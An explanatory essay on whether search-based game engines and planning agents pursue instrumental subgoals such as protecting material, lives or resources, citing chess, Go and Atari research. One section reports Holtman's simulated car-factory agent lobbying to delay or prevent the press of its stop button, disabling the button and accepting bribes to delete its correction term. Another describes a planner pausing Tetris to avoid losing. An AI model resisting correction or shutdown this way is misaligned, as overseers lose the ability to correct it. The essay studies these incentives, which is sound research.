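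That improvement may have had another cause, since random changes also stop a program from repeating the same cycle of moves. Heuser tried a version that always broke ties in favour of the move that led to the largest number of best-scoring positions. This version solved far fewer puzzles than the ordinary evaluation function, which Heuser thought might be because it got stuck in cycles more often.

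## What game engines show about material, safety and winning

Beal and Smith's program received no information about chess beyond the rules, but most engines receive more. If programmers gave an engine a value for each piece, its tendency to take pieces is weak evidence about what search produces by itself. Engines that receive only the result of the game provide better evidence, especially in positions where extra material can no longer change that result.

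The table sorts some well-known programs by where their scores come from. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source program that volunteers built on AlphaZero's design.

| Program | How it scores a position where the search stops | Source of any stored value for material |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 11 (2020) | Sum of hand-tuned terms | Programmers |
| Stockfish 19 (2026) | Neural network | Training on positions that an Lc0 network scored |
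| AlphaZero and Lc0 | Neural network | Training on the results of games |
| Early Monte Carlo Go programs | Random moves to the end of the game | None |
| Endgame tablebase | Exact outcome from a table | None |

### From hand-written to learned scores

Stockfish 11 was the last version of the engine to rely entirely on a hand-written evaluation function. Its release notes mention improved scoring of attacks on the king. Material and king safety are therefore explicit subgoals of the program under the definition given earlier, which is enough to explain why it protects both.

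Later in 2020, Stockfish 12 added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Against version 11, it typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost. A pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed. Before Stockfish 15.1, an evaluation of +1 meant an advantage of one pawn, but that version redefined it as a 50% chance of winning. In 2024, Stockfish 16.1 dropped the hand-written evaluation, though it still counted material to choose which of two networks would evaluate a position.

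Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, has a single network again. People still choose some of its inputs, such as features for pairs of pawns, but training sets the weights. The network trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Lc0 network, and Lc0 learned from game results. Anything the Stockfish network has learned about the value of a queen therefore comes indirectly from game results.

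Top-level chess evidently doesn't require a hand-written evaluation. Stockfish remains the strongest chess engine. It beat the newcomer Reckless 59 to 41 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in early 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Chessdom also reported that Lc0, Stockfish's opponent in ten of the previous eleven finals, came third in the qualifying division with 31 points to Stockfish's 35.

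### Piece values from results alone

AlphaZero learned only from wins, draws and losses, but its games still allow an estimate of what each piece is worth. Tomašev and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained it separately on ordinary chess and on nine variants with slightly different rules. Each version then played 10,000 games against itself at about a second per move. From these games they fitted a model that predicts the result using only the difference in piece counts:

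$$g(s) = \tanh\Bigl(w_0 + \sum_i w_i d_i\Bigr)$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is how many more pieces of type *i* the player has than the opponent, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight on that difference. The tanh function maps the total to a value between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Dividing each weight by the pawn weight gives each piece's value in pawns.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
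| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The values for ordinary chess are close to the textbook ones of 3, 3, 5 and 9. In torpedo chess, pawns can advance two squares at a time from anywhere on the board, and in pawn-sideways chess they can also move sideways. Pawns are stronger in both variants, so every other piece is worth fewer pawns. Accordingly, in pawn-sideways chess AlphaZero frequently exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns, which would usually be a bad trade in ordinary chess.

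An engine with hand-written piece values would need new ones for each variant, whereas AlphaZero only had to train on games under the new rules. We would expect this if pieces matter to AlphaZero only as a means of winning. But the fitted model isn't part of AlphaZero. An extra queen would predict victory in games between any two competent players, including two programs that estimated the queen's worth by search alone.

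### Why exact outcomes can let a win drift

An endgame tablebase contains exact outcomes, which programmers compute in advance by working backwards from finished games, rather than learned or hand-written estimates. The Syzygy tables cover positions with up to seven pieces, except those where castling is still possible, according to *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing* in the documentation for the python-chess programming library. One set of tables gives win, draw or loss, and another gives the distance to the next capture or pawn move.

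A chess program can have perfect information about outcomes and still fail to win a won game. Suppose White can either give checkmate from position A or retreat to position B, from which its only move is back to A. White is winning in both positions, so both moves from A have a value of +1. A program that chooses any move with the highest value may shuttle between A and B without ever giving mate. If it does, each move is optimal by that measure, but the game eventually ends in a draw by repetition or under the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

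The problem arises because the discount factor is 1, so a win is worth the same however many moves away it is. If the discount factor were 0.99 per move, a win five moves away would be worth 0.951 and a win thirty moves away 0.740, so the program would choose the faster win.

Distance tables can also lead a program to give up material. They measure the distance to the next capture or pawn move, which resets the fifty-move count. Always minimising that distance can produce very unnatural play, because captures by either side reset the count. If the quickest way to reset it is to force the opponent to take a rook, and the position is still won afterwards, the program gives up the rook. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Ronald de Man, who created the Syzygy tables, suggested that an engine should use its ordinary search to choose among the winning moves and switch to the distance table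 only if it stops making progress.

Neither set of tables assigns a value to material. A program that relies on them keeps its rook when losing it would turn a win into a draw, or when keeping it shortens the distance.

### Giving up points and pieces once the win is secure

Engines that learn from results alone show a similar indifference long before a tablebase applies. AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, evaluated positions partly with a network that predicted the winner but not the margin. In Go the player with more points at the end wins, and the smallest margin under the usual rules is half a point. Michael Redmond, a professional player who reviewed AlphaGo's games against itself, often found that the winning side wasted points near the end. It might lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with twenty moves left and then win by only 0.5.

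Some of AlphaGo's wasteful moves didn't reduce its risk at all, so they can't be explained as the caution of a human player who gives up a few points to settle a dangerous area of the board. Redmond's explanation was that the win was already certain, so the objective no longer favoured the better moves. If every reasonable move wins, a program that scores only the result doesn't rate a win by 2.5 points above a narrower one. The early Monte Carlo Go programs that Plaat describes had an objective of the same form.

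Tomašev and colleagues tested AlphaZero on a chess variant that lets players capture their own pieces, which can open a line of attack. AlphaZero made such captures in 52.5% of games, and 86.9% of the captured pieces were pawns. About 1% of the captures removed its own queen, mostly for no purpose in positions it was already winning. Tomašev and colleagues attribute these queen captures to the training, which gave AlphaZero no incentive to win quickly. In another variant, where stalemating the opponent also counts as a win, AlphaZero often gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate.

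Users noticed the same tendency in Lc0. In the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*, one user complained that it played aimlessly in a basic queen ending with three pieces left, despite having access to the Syzygy tables. It could reach a winning endgame "in grandmasterly fashion" but then took as long as possible to finish. In *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, another user pointed out that Lc0 gets no extra reward for winning early. If a win in 100 moves earned 1 point and a win in 90 moves earned 1.1, Lc0 would learn to give mate earlier. We can't tell from forum complaints how common the problem was, but Lc0's developers also recognised it and tried to fix it.

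These cases are stronger evidence than good play, because a competent player guards its queen in an even game whether the queen's value is programmed in or derived from winning. The difference shows when the queen no longer affects the result. An engine with a fixed bonus of 900 points for its queen will keep the queen in a won position unless its search finds a mate or another large gain that makes up for losing it, but AlphaZero sometimes gave its queen away for nothing.

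But this evidence doesn't rule out a learned representation of material. The model that Tomašev and colleagues fitted uses only piece counts, yet its prediction also barely changes with material in won positions, because tanh flattens out near 1. Suppose losing a certain piece lowers the sum inside tanh by 1. In an even position, the predicted result falls from 0 to −0.76. If the sum starts at 3, the prediction falls only from 0.995 to 0.964. A network could therefore use piece counts to estimate the result and still give almost the same estimate after an unnecessary sacrifice in a won game. So although the careless endgames show that AlphaZero doesn't value its queen in itself, its network may still represent the queen's value as a means of winning.

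### Adding a reason to win well

Developers have since added the missing preferences by hand. In May 2020, Lc0 (2020) announced support for a "moves left head", an extra network output that predicts how long the game will last. The developers hoped it would lead the search to shorter wins and reduce "shuffling", or moves that make no progress. Haque (2021) describes this output alongside another that gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The moves-left output resembles a distance table, but its distances are estimates. It doesn't score material either, but a program that prefers short wins usually has a reason to keep its queen, because mating without one tends to take longer.

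KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, changes the objective itself. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced it, gives the formula. If *x* is the final score difference in points, KataGo's search maximises the expected value of

$$u(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x) + c\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, *x*<sub>0</sub> is the score difference that the network predicts at the start of the search, *b* is the width of the board, and *c* sets how much weight points get. In KataGo's main training run, *c* was 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 afterwards. The arctangent flattens far from *x*<sub>0</sub>, so the program gains little from trying for a huge but unlikely margin.

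Suppose KataGo's expected score is a 10.5-point win on a full-size board, where *b* is 19. With *c* at 0.4, a certain win by 10.5 points is worth 1, and a certain win by half a point is worth about 0.88. KataGo would accept up to about a 5.8% risk of losing by half a point to keep the extra ten points. A program that scored only wins and losses would accept no risk for extra points.

The KataGo project page lists "reducing slack play in the endgame when winning" among the benefits, along with stronger play when far behind in handicap games, where one side starts with an advantage. In both situations, a program that scores only the result has little to guide it because almost every move leads to the same outcome.

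KataGo's preference for points is part of its final objective, so it isn't an intermediate aim. The developer had to add it because search for wins alone didn't produce it in these positions. KataGo's network also predicts which player will own each location on the board when the game ends. In a short run without the ownership and score targets, the network needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. But the ownership map isn't a term in the formula above, so a program can represent territory in detail without placing a separate value on each piece of it.

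### Losses beyond the horizon

An engine that protects its pieces or king through search can only respond to losses that the search finds. Sometimes it gives up material merely to delay a loss beyond its search depth. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and correspondence chess champion, named this the horizon effect in the 1970s.

Suppose a program is playing Black and scores material at its search horizon, with a pawn worth 1 and a bishop worth 3. White is about to capture a bishop that can't escape. Black can give check with a pawn, and White's only legal reply is to take it. The table shows the scores for a search of two half-moves (Black's move and White's reply) and a search of four.

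| Search depth | Score if Black lets the bishop go | Score if Black gives check first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 half-moves | −3 | −1 | Check |
| 4 half-moves | −3 | −4 | Let the bishop go |

At the shallower depth, the program gives up the pawn because the search stops before White takes the bishop. The bishop is still trapped on the next turn, so the program loses both the pawn and the bishop. Searching to four half-moves prevents this only if Black has a single check of this kind. If Black has two, the program can give up both pawns, because the search ends with a score of −2, and the final loss is 5.

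Engines usually extend the search through any pending captures before they score a position, which prevents many errors but not this one. After White takes the pawn, it is Black's turn, and if Black has nothing worth capturing, the extension ends with the bishop still on the board.

Here the short horizon hides the failure of protection, whereas in the coffee example it hid the benefit of self-protection. The program has a written score for material, and its search keeps that score high for two more half-moves by giving up a pawn. An observer might take the sacrifice for a clever defence, although it makes the position worse.

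A planner that scores only wins and losses has a version of the same problem. If it scores unfinished games as 0 and finds that the opponent can force mate, it will sacrifice its queen to delay the mate beyond its search horizon. The sacrifice makes no difference against a perfect opponent, because the game is lost anyway, but it can lose a game the planner might have saved if the opponent had overlooked the mate.

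### Traps that Monte Carlo tree search misses

Monte Carlo tree search has no fixed horizon, but it can miss a loss only a few moves away. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied these losses, which they call shallow traps, in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*. A trap is the position after a bad move, when the opponent can force a win within a small number of half-moves. That number is the trap's level. In a level-3 trap, the opponent moves, then wins on the next turn however the player replies.

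Such traps are common in chess. Ramanujan and colleagues checked positions from several stages of 200 grandmaster games. After 47 half-moves, roughly 12% of the positions had at least one legal move that led into a trap of level 5 or less. The researchers then tested whether UCT, the standard version of Monte Carlo tree search, could recognise these moves after examining about as many positions as minimax needs to find the trap. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, the trap move should score −1.

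| Level of trap | UCT's score for the move it rated best | UCT's score for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

Each row covers a single position, so the exact figures mean little, but at levels 5 and 7 UCT scores a losing move almost the same as its top-ranked move. UCT may have stopped searching the trap move too early. To test this, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside the trap. UCT then quickly found the forced loss at level 3. At level 5 it still scored the position above −0.15 after running ten times as many simulations as the number of positions minimax needed to examine, and at level 7 it found the loss in only some runs.

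UCT has difficulty with traps because it averages the results of its simulations. Suppose every position has 30 legal moves, and only one of the opponent's moves at each turn preserves the forced win. If the simulations chose moves at random, one in 30 would follow the winning line in a level-1 trap, one in 900 in a level-3 trap, where the opponent has to find two moves, and one in 27,000 in a level-5 trap. The other simulations end in a mixture of wins, losses and draws, which keeps the average near zero. UCT shifts its simulations towards moves that have done well, but it first needs some evidence of which ones those are. Ramanujan and colleagues found that, with a level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time deeper than level 5, exploring long continuations of a game that should already have been over.

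A good evaluation function makes up for only part of this. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman replaced UCT's random playouts with GNU Chess's hand-written evaluation. With only 1,000 simulations per move, this version scored 96.5% against ordinary UCT with 10,000. But even with 50,000, it was only about as strong as a minimax search two half-moves deep that used the same evaluation. Scoring features such as material greatly improved UCT's play, but it couldn't replace a systematic check for immediate danger.

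Minimax does best in chess when it has a good evaluation function and can check every reply in the next few moves. The comparison doesn't show that it is always the better search. When Ramanujan and colleagues removed all chess knowledge except the rules from both programs, UCT scored 94% against a four-level minimax search and 96% against a six-level one.

Go has far fewer traps of this kind, because the result depends on territory across the whole board and a game rarely ends suddenly. But it has long forced captures called ladders, in which one player threatens the same stones move after move until they can't escape. KataGo's network receives an input that marks stones a ladder can capture, so it doesn't have to discover every ladder by simulation. Researchers have used adversarial attacks to expose other weaknesses in strong Go programs.

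The experiments with UCT predate AlphaZero, whose network can assign a low value to a dangerous position before the search finds the forced loss. Engines of this type still sometimes misjudge danger to the king. Sadler's *Anatomy of a blunder* describes a 2021 championship game in which Lc0 defended a slightly worse position against Stockfish. Lc0 moved its king to a corner square where it later became vulnerable, then played its next two moves very quickly while Stockfish's evaluation rose to nearly a pawn's advantage.

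## Planning agents in video games and simulated worlds

In 2013, a planning program avoided losing at Tetris by using the pause button. A chess engine has no such option, because no legal move prevents the game from ending.

### The program that paused Tetris

Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, set out to play Nintendo Entertainment System games without programming in their rules. The console has only 2,048 bytes of main memory, and its games usually store values such as the score, the level and the player's position at fixed locations in it. Murphy assumed that winning always means some of these values go up.

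The program measures progress with ordered lists of bytes rather than single numbers, because the level number falls when the player moves from world 1, level 4 to world 2, level 1. It compares lists as a dictionary orders words, looking at the second byte only if the first is tied, so world 2, level 1 ranks above world 1, level 4. Murphy played each game briefly, and the program searched the recording for lists that never went down over some stretch of play. It gave more weight to lists that ended the recording higher than they began. These weighted lists are its final objective.

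The program uses an emulator, software that reproduces the console exactly, as its world model. It keeps 40 possible futures, each a sequence of button presses lasting up to 800 frames, or about 13 seconds. At each decision it considers 40 options for the next sixth of a second and simulates each option followed by each future. It then compares the memory at the end of these 1,600 simulations with the present memory, and plays the option whose successful futures raise the objective most.

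The program played Tetris badly. It never completed a line, and it stacked pieces as fast as it could, perhaps because each placed piece earns a few points. It paused the game just before the piece that would have ended it, and never unpaused.

Murphy gave the program no goal of staying in the game. The search only had to find that the game's memory scored better after a pause than after a defeat. The program also paused in difficult situations in Bubble Bobble. Murphy suggests that a paused game there probably counts as modest progress because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, keep rising. The objective for Tetris seems to have included similar counters. If so, pausing served the program's actual objective without helping it play Tetris.

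The pause also depended on which buttons Murphy happened to press while recording his play. The program builds its futures from short runs of those button presses, and he had pressed Start to get through the menus. If he hadn't, the program would probably have had no way to pause.

With the same search and settings, the program often let its character die. After finishing the second level of Super Mario Bros., it made Mario jump straight into the first pit of the third. Murphy's explanation is that the objective didn't include lives, dying set Mario back by only one screen, and the other futures were probably making little progress. In Bubble Bobble, the program wasted the dinosaur Bub's early lives because dying was a quick way to return him to the corner of the screen. On his last life, it played more carefully and once kept the game paused for about a thousand frames until it found a promising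 future.

A fixed bonus for staying alive would have counted against all of these deaths. The search avoided death only when death lowered the objective and the search looked far enough ahead to detect the drop. The game's memory barely changes when Mario dies, so Murphy had to extend the longest simulated futures past the delay before Mario reappears. The evidence comes from a few runs, and Murphy offers his explanations as guesses, but a stored survival goal would explain the pattern less well.

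### Lost lives in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment lets programs play dozens of Atari games in an emulator, with changes in the score as rewards. Many of the games give the player several lives, and in some, such as Breakout, losing a life does not reduce the score.

Bandres, Bonet and Geffner (2018), in *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time*, built a planner that searches ahead in this emulator. It simulates random sequences of actions, drops a sequence once it stops producing anything new on the screen, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest score. They warn that such a planner may choose actions that lead to an early and unnecessary death, so they also tested a version that subtracts 500,000 for each death and multiplies other negative rewards by 50,000. The table gives average scores over five runs, with half a second or 32 seconds of planning per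 decision.

| Game | 0.5 s, no penalty | 0.5 s, penalty | 32 s, no penalty | 32 s, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 82.4 | 86.2 | 36.0 | 336.4 |
| Q*bert | 3,375 | 15,970 | 8,390 | 26,875 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,620 |
| Time Pilot | 7,640 | 3,540 | 8,140 | 5,480 |

In Breakout, the penalty raised the score more than ninefold at 32 seconds. Without it, 64 times as much planning time didn't raise the score. The score fell, but five runs are too few to conclude much from the drop. The emulator models the game perfectly, including what happens when the lives run out, so the planner had full information about death.

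The planner probably did not search far enough ahead to detect the harm in losing a spare life. Dittadi, Drachmann and Bolander (2020), in *Planning from Pixels in Atari with Learned Symbolic Representations*, used the same kind of planner with different visual features. They found that increasing the planning time from half a second to 32 seconds produced many more simulated sequences but not longer ones. Losing a spare life hurts the player only later, when the lives run out sooner, and that is often beyond the end of every simulated sequence.

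The penalty is an explicit subgoal, and like most such subgoals it applies even where it doesn't help, for example when a risk is worth losing a life. Dittadi and colleagues found that the version with penalties scored at least as well in 68% of games and worse in the rest. In Time Pilot, the penalty lowered scores at both planning times.

### Treating a lost life as the end of the game

Discounting makes learning agents similarly short-sighted about losing lives. Suppose an agent earns one point per step and has three lives that can each last 500 steps. The table shows how much of its expected discounted reward it loses by dying at the start of a life.

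| Discount factor | First life | Second life | Last life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 100% |
| 0.999 | 19% | 38% | 100% |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has almost no incentive to preserve anything but its last life, and Bub behaved this way. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) reports that most Atari agents used 0.99. Its own agent used 0.999, which lengthens the effective horizon from about 100 steps to about 1,000.

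The developers of DQN, the deep reinforcement learning program mentioned earlier, got around this by ending the training episode whenever the agent lost a life, even though the game continued. No reward can follow the end of an episode, so the agent learned to assign zero value to losing any life, as if it were its last. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) points out that in games with positive rewards, this essentially trains the agent to avoid losing a life "at all costs".

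The programmers here have given the agent false information about what happens after a death, although the reward has no term for survival. If a planner learned its world model from such episodes, its search could lead it to act with extreme caution even though its objective contains only points. That caution would be weak evidence about what a planner has reason to do in the real game.

In Breakout, a version of DQN that received a signal when it lost a life improved much faster than one that didn't. About halfway through training, the version without the signal reached similar scores, but with much more variation. DQN doesn't plan, but this result suggests that an agent rewarded only with points can learn to protect its lives.

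The life-loss signal can also do harm. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for such experiments, found that the signal helped in some of the simpler games but got in the way in others, because the agent couldn't learn what losing a life really leads to. In Pitfall, for example, *Go-Explore* (2019) explains that a player who enters a room from the right and promptly dies reappears on the left, past any hazards in the middle. An agent trained to avoid dying at all costs would never find this shortcut. Turner mentions an agent that died on purpose before a level where points were harder to get at first.

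*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recommended ending episodes only when the game is over, rather than whenever the agent loses a life, but practice still varied. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero that also uses tree search, among the methods that use information about lives. Dreamer, the agent that the paper introduces, doesn't use it. So if EfficientZero avoids losing lives, the training signal may be the reason, and its scores are hard to compare with those of agents trained without it. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested one agent with and without the signal on three games and concluded that such comparisons are invalid.

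The agents in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) received no points and no signal that a game was over. They were rewarded only for reaching situations they couldn't yet predict. When one game ended, the next began, so death was something "to be avoided only if it is boring". It often is boring, because it returns the agent to a familiar starting point. These agents weren't planners, but a reward for something other than survival was enough to give them a reason to stay alive.

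### Rewards that already contain subgoals

Games about gathering and building seem like the obvious place to test whether planners collect resources. In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the player collects wood and stone, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights monsters. Dreamer learned to do many of these things. It also learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes many steps, from collecting wood to making an iron pickaxe.

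The standard rewards in Crafter and the Minecraft diamond task include points for intermediate steps. Crafter gives a point the first time in an episode that the player reaches each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood. It also adds a small reward when health rises and subtracts one when health falls. The Minecraft task gives a point for each of twelve items in the progression from a log to a diamond, so an agent that collected everything except the diamond would get eleven points.

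An agent that gathers wood under these rules is therefore pursuing part of its final objective. The behaviour would be instrumental if the diamond were the only source of reward and the agent still collected wood. Designers reward the intermediate items because an agent that explores at random would almost never reach a diamond, and so would have no reward to learn from. Designers are thus most likely to reward gathering directly in the tasks where instrumental gathering would be most impressive.

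Dreamer is also an awkward test case because it doesn't search when it acts. During training, it simulates futures with its world model and learns a policy from them, which it then follows. If it collected wood only to get a diamond, that habit could be stored in the policy.

Even in a well-known game, the scoring can reward a subgoal by mistake. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses tree search to explore difficult games, reports a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that awards points for losing a key in a certain room. The key reappears after a while, so an agent can fetch it repeatedly for unlimited points and never leave the level. Someone who saw only the key-fetching might mistake it for preparation to open doors.

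### What a learned model leaves out

Murphy's program and the Atari planners searched in emulators, which contain the whole game. A planner with a learned model can only search what its model has captured. Dreamer's model, for example, predicts the next state, the reward and a "continue" flag that indicates whether the game has ended. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Through Guided Search* (2024) ran Monte Carlo tree search on this model without training it further. Such a search can avoid a game over because the model predicts when the game ends. It can't avoid an event that the model leaves out, just as a chess engine can't plan around a power cut.

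The same limit applies to resources. Suppose a game contains a rope that lets the player reach a treasure, but nobody used the rope in the games the model learned from. If the model predicts that the rope does nothing, every simulated future with the rope scores the same as the matching future without it, no matter how long the planner searches. A purely search-based planner would leave the rope behind until new experience corrected its model, while a planner given a bonus for picking up objects would take it anyway.

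MuZero's training adjusts the model only to predict rewards, the likely result and good moves, so the model need not keep track of anything else. An object that never affected any of these in MuZero's games could be missing from the hidden state even if it was always visible on screen.

Learned models also get less reliable the further ahead they predict. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time, a ten-step prediction is entirely right about 90% of the time and a fifty-step prediction about 61%. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) describes an agent that learned inside a model that predicts the screen, and reports that short simulations were crucial for this reason. The agent did slightly better with a discount factor of 0.95 than with the other values tested, perhaps because heavier discounting makes it rely less on distant predictions. Both choices shorten the agent's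 horizon, so fewer kinds of preparation can bring a reward within it.

An agent can score highly without having a good world model. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) froze the world models of trained agents and derived new policies from them. For an agent called STORM, the new policy scored lower than the original agent in all 26 games tested, and in Breakout the score dropped from 36.9 to zero. With a second agent's model, the score in Gopher fell from 4,354 to 837, though in Demon Attack the new policy did better than the original. A likely reason for the drops is that a model is most accurate in the situations its own agent kept visiting, and a new policy reaches different ones. A search also reaches different situations when it considers unusual plans, such as gathering resources in a way the agent has never tried.

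Errors in the model can also lead a planner to collect a useless object. The search compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, so if the model wrongly predicts a large reward somewhere, the search will tend to find it. An observer could mistake this for a stored desire for the object.

### A factory that lobbies against its stop button

Simulations can avoid imperfect models by giving the planner an exact copy of its world. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) gives such a copy to an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. (A corrigible agent doesn't resist when authorised people change its goals.) At each step the agent can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 point each. After step 6, the public presses a button that changes the value of a new petrol car to −2, so the agent then builds electric cars.

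The agent can also build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. It considers every possible course of action and picks the one with the highest discounted total, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its objective counts cars and says nothing about keeping the button unpressed. What the agent does depends on how many steps of delay it can buy with one step of lobbying:

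| Delay per step of lobbying | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never lobbies; the press comes after step 6 |
| 0.2 | Lobbies once, in step 6; the press comes after step 7 |
| 2 | Lobbies in every second step from step 6; the press never comes |
| 5 | Lobbies in every fifth step from step 6; the press never comes |

In the second row, the agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2 points, to lobby in step 6. It can then build petrol cars in step 7, which gives 20 points instead of 10, and the extra 10 points are worth 9 after discounting. In the last two rows, the agent lobbies no more often than it needs to and waits until the press is imminent, because later losses are discounted more.

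Holtman could also stop the lobbying by changing how many points each electric car earned after the press. With the delay set at 0.6, the agent lobbied for a later press when that value was 0.5, 1 or 1.5. At 2 points it did not lobby, because the factory earned 20 points per step with or without the press. At 2.5 points and above, it lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman changed only this value in the reward function and kept the search the same. The lobbying therefore came from comparing rewards before and after the press, not from a separate aim of keeping the button unpressed.

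The simulation's result follows from its setup, because the agent knows its world perfectly, its designer gave it a means of interfering, and the best plan can be calculated from the numbers. The simulation confirms that the conditions for self-preservation worked out for the coffee robot also apply when people change a planner's goal without turning it off. It doesn't show how often real systems will meet those conditions.

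Holtman's agent can work out the effect of lobbying before trying it, whereas some other agents have to learn what a stop button does. AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 collection of small test worlds, includes one with such a button. Holtman notes that the agents supplied with the collection all use reinforcement learning and can show various shortcomings in how they learn. If one of them leaves the button alone, it may not have discovered that interfering would increase its reward.

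Holtman points out that choosing the value of electric cars in advance is a fragile solution, because if people set the value only when they press the button, the agent can lobby to influence that too. Holtman instead proposes a correction term that compensates the agent at the moment of the press. After step 6, the remaining 19 steps are worth about 173 points with petrol cars and 86.5 with electric ones, so the agent receives the difference of 86.5 points all at once. It then gains nothing by delaying the press, and since lobbying means making fewer cars, it does not lobby at any of the strengths tested.

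The correction cancels only the incentive that comes from the change of goal. When Holtman added an action that disabled the button and also raised that step's production by 1%, the agent was willing to use it. When the action lowered production by 1% instead, the agent did not use it.

In another test, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its own correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and afterwards it lobbies as before. It has some reason to keep the term, because a successor without it would make choices that score worse by the present objective, but a few extra cars outweigh that reason. When Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. Holtman warns that a very high penalty has drawbacks, since the agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward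 function from meteorites, or hand over two cars to anyone who made even a feeble threat to alter it.

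## Behavioural tests that separate the two accounts

Holtman stopped the car factory's lobbying by changing one number in its reward function. The same approach can test any behaviour that looks like a subgoal, by removing the reason for the behaviour and checking whether it stops. If a planner gathers a resource only because its search finds that the resource helps, it should stop at its first decision after its world model is updated to show that the resource has become useless. If gathering the resource is a represented subgoal, the planner should continue.

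Stopping is good evidence against a fixed subgoal, but persistence is weaker evidence for one because it can have other causes. The lookup table for the corridor, for example, also kept fetching a useless key. Psychologists had the same difficulty interpreting persistence in rats.

### Outcome devaluation

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson were among the first to use outcome devaluation to test whether an animal acts for the sake of a result. *Investigating habits* describes the procedure. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then give it the food together with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, until it dislikes the food. They return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. The rat should now press less if it was pressing because it expected food it wanted, but just as much if it was pressing out of habit.

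The lever delivers nothing in the test because otherwise the rat could learn from the new, unpleasant results of pressing. Even a habit would then fade, and the experimenters couldn't tell the two kinds of rat apart.

With long practice, rats' lever-pressing can stop depending on its outcome. Moderately trained rats press less after the outcome is devalued, while heavily trained rats keep pressing, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. This change is harder to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments in which long practice failed to create habits.

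Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if devaluation leaves the outcome with some of its value, researchers may mistake a goal-directed action for a habit. Researchers testing a planner could make an equivalent mistake if they change the world without checking that the world model reflects the change.

### The two-step task

Devaluation changes what a result is worth. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task, which tests whether a person uses knowledge of where each choice tends to lead. The person first chooses left or right. Left leads to a yellow screen 70% of the time and a green one 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. On each screen the person makes another choice, which may win money, and the chances of winning change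 slowly.

Trials with an unlikely transition help separate the two accounts. Suppose someone chooses left, lands on green, which happens only 30% of the time after that choice, and wins. Someone who repeats rewarded choices will go left again. Someone who plans will raise their estimate for green, say from 0.5 to 0.6, and leave yellow at 0.5. Left is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the planner switches to right. Daw and colleagues found that both planning and the tendency to repeat rewarded choices influenced people's decisions.

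The two-step task can show that a system plans, but finding out what it plans for takes a test like devaluation. A planner with a stored bonus for seeing green screens would also use the transition probabilities, because it needs them to reach green.

### Planners that fail to adapt

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) introduces a devaluation test for programs that learn a world model. The environment has two goals, worth 4 and 2 points. Once the agent has learned to head for the first goal from most places, the reward for reaching that goal drops to 1. The agent then trains while confined to a small zone around the first goal, where it can learn that the goal has lost value but can't practise heading for the second. An agent that plans should still work out how to switch to the second goal, since none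 of the routes have changed.

The model-based programs PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed this test, as MuZero had in earlier work. But Wan and colleagues traced the failures to causes other than a fixed preference for the first goal. When DreamerV2 kept its old training data, its model continued to predict too high a reward at that goal. When the researchers cleared the old data, the model learned the new reward but no longer predicted the rewards elsewhere correctly.

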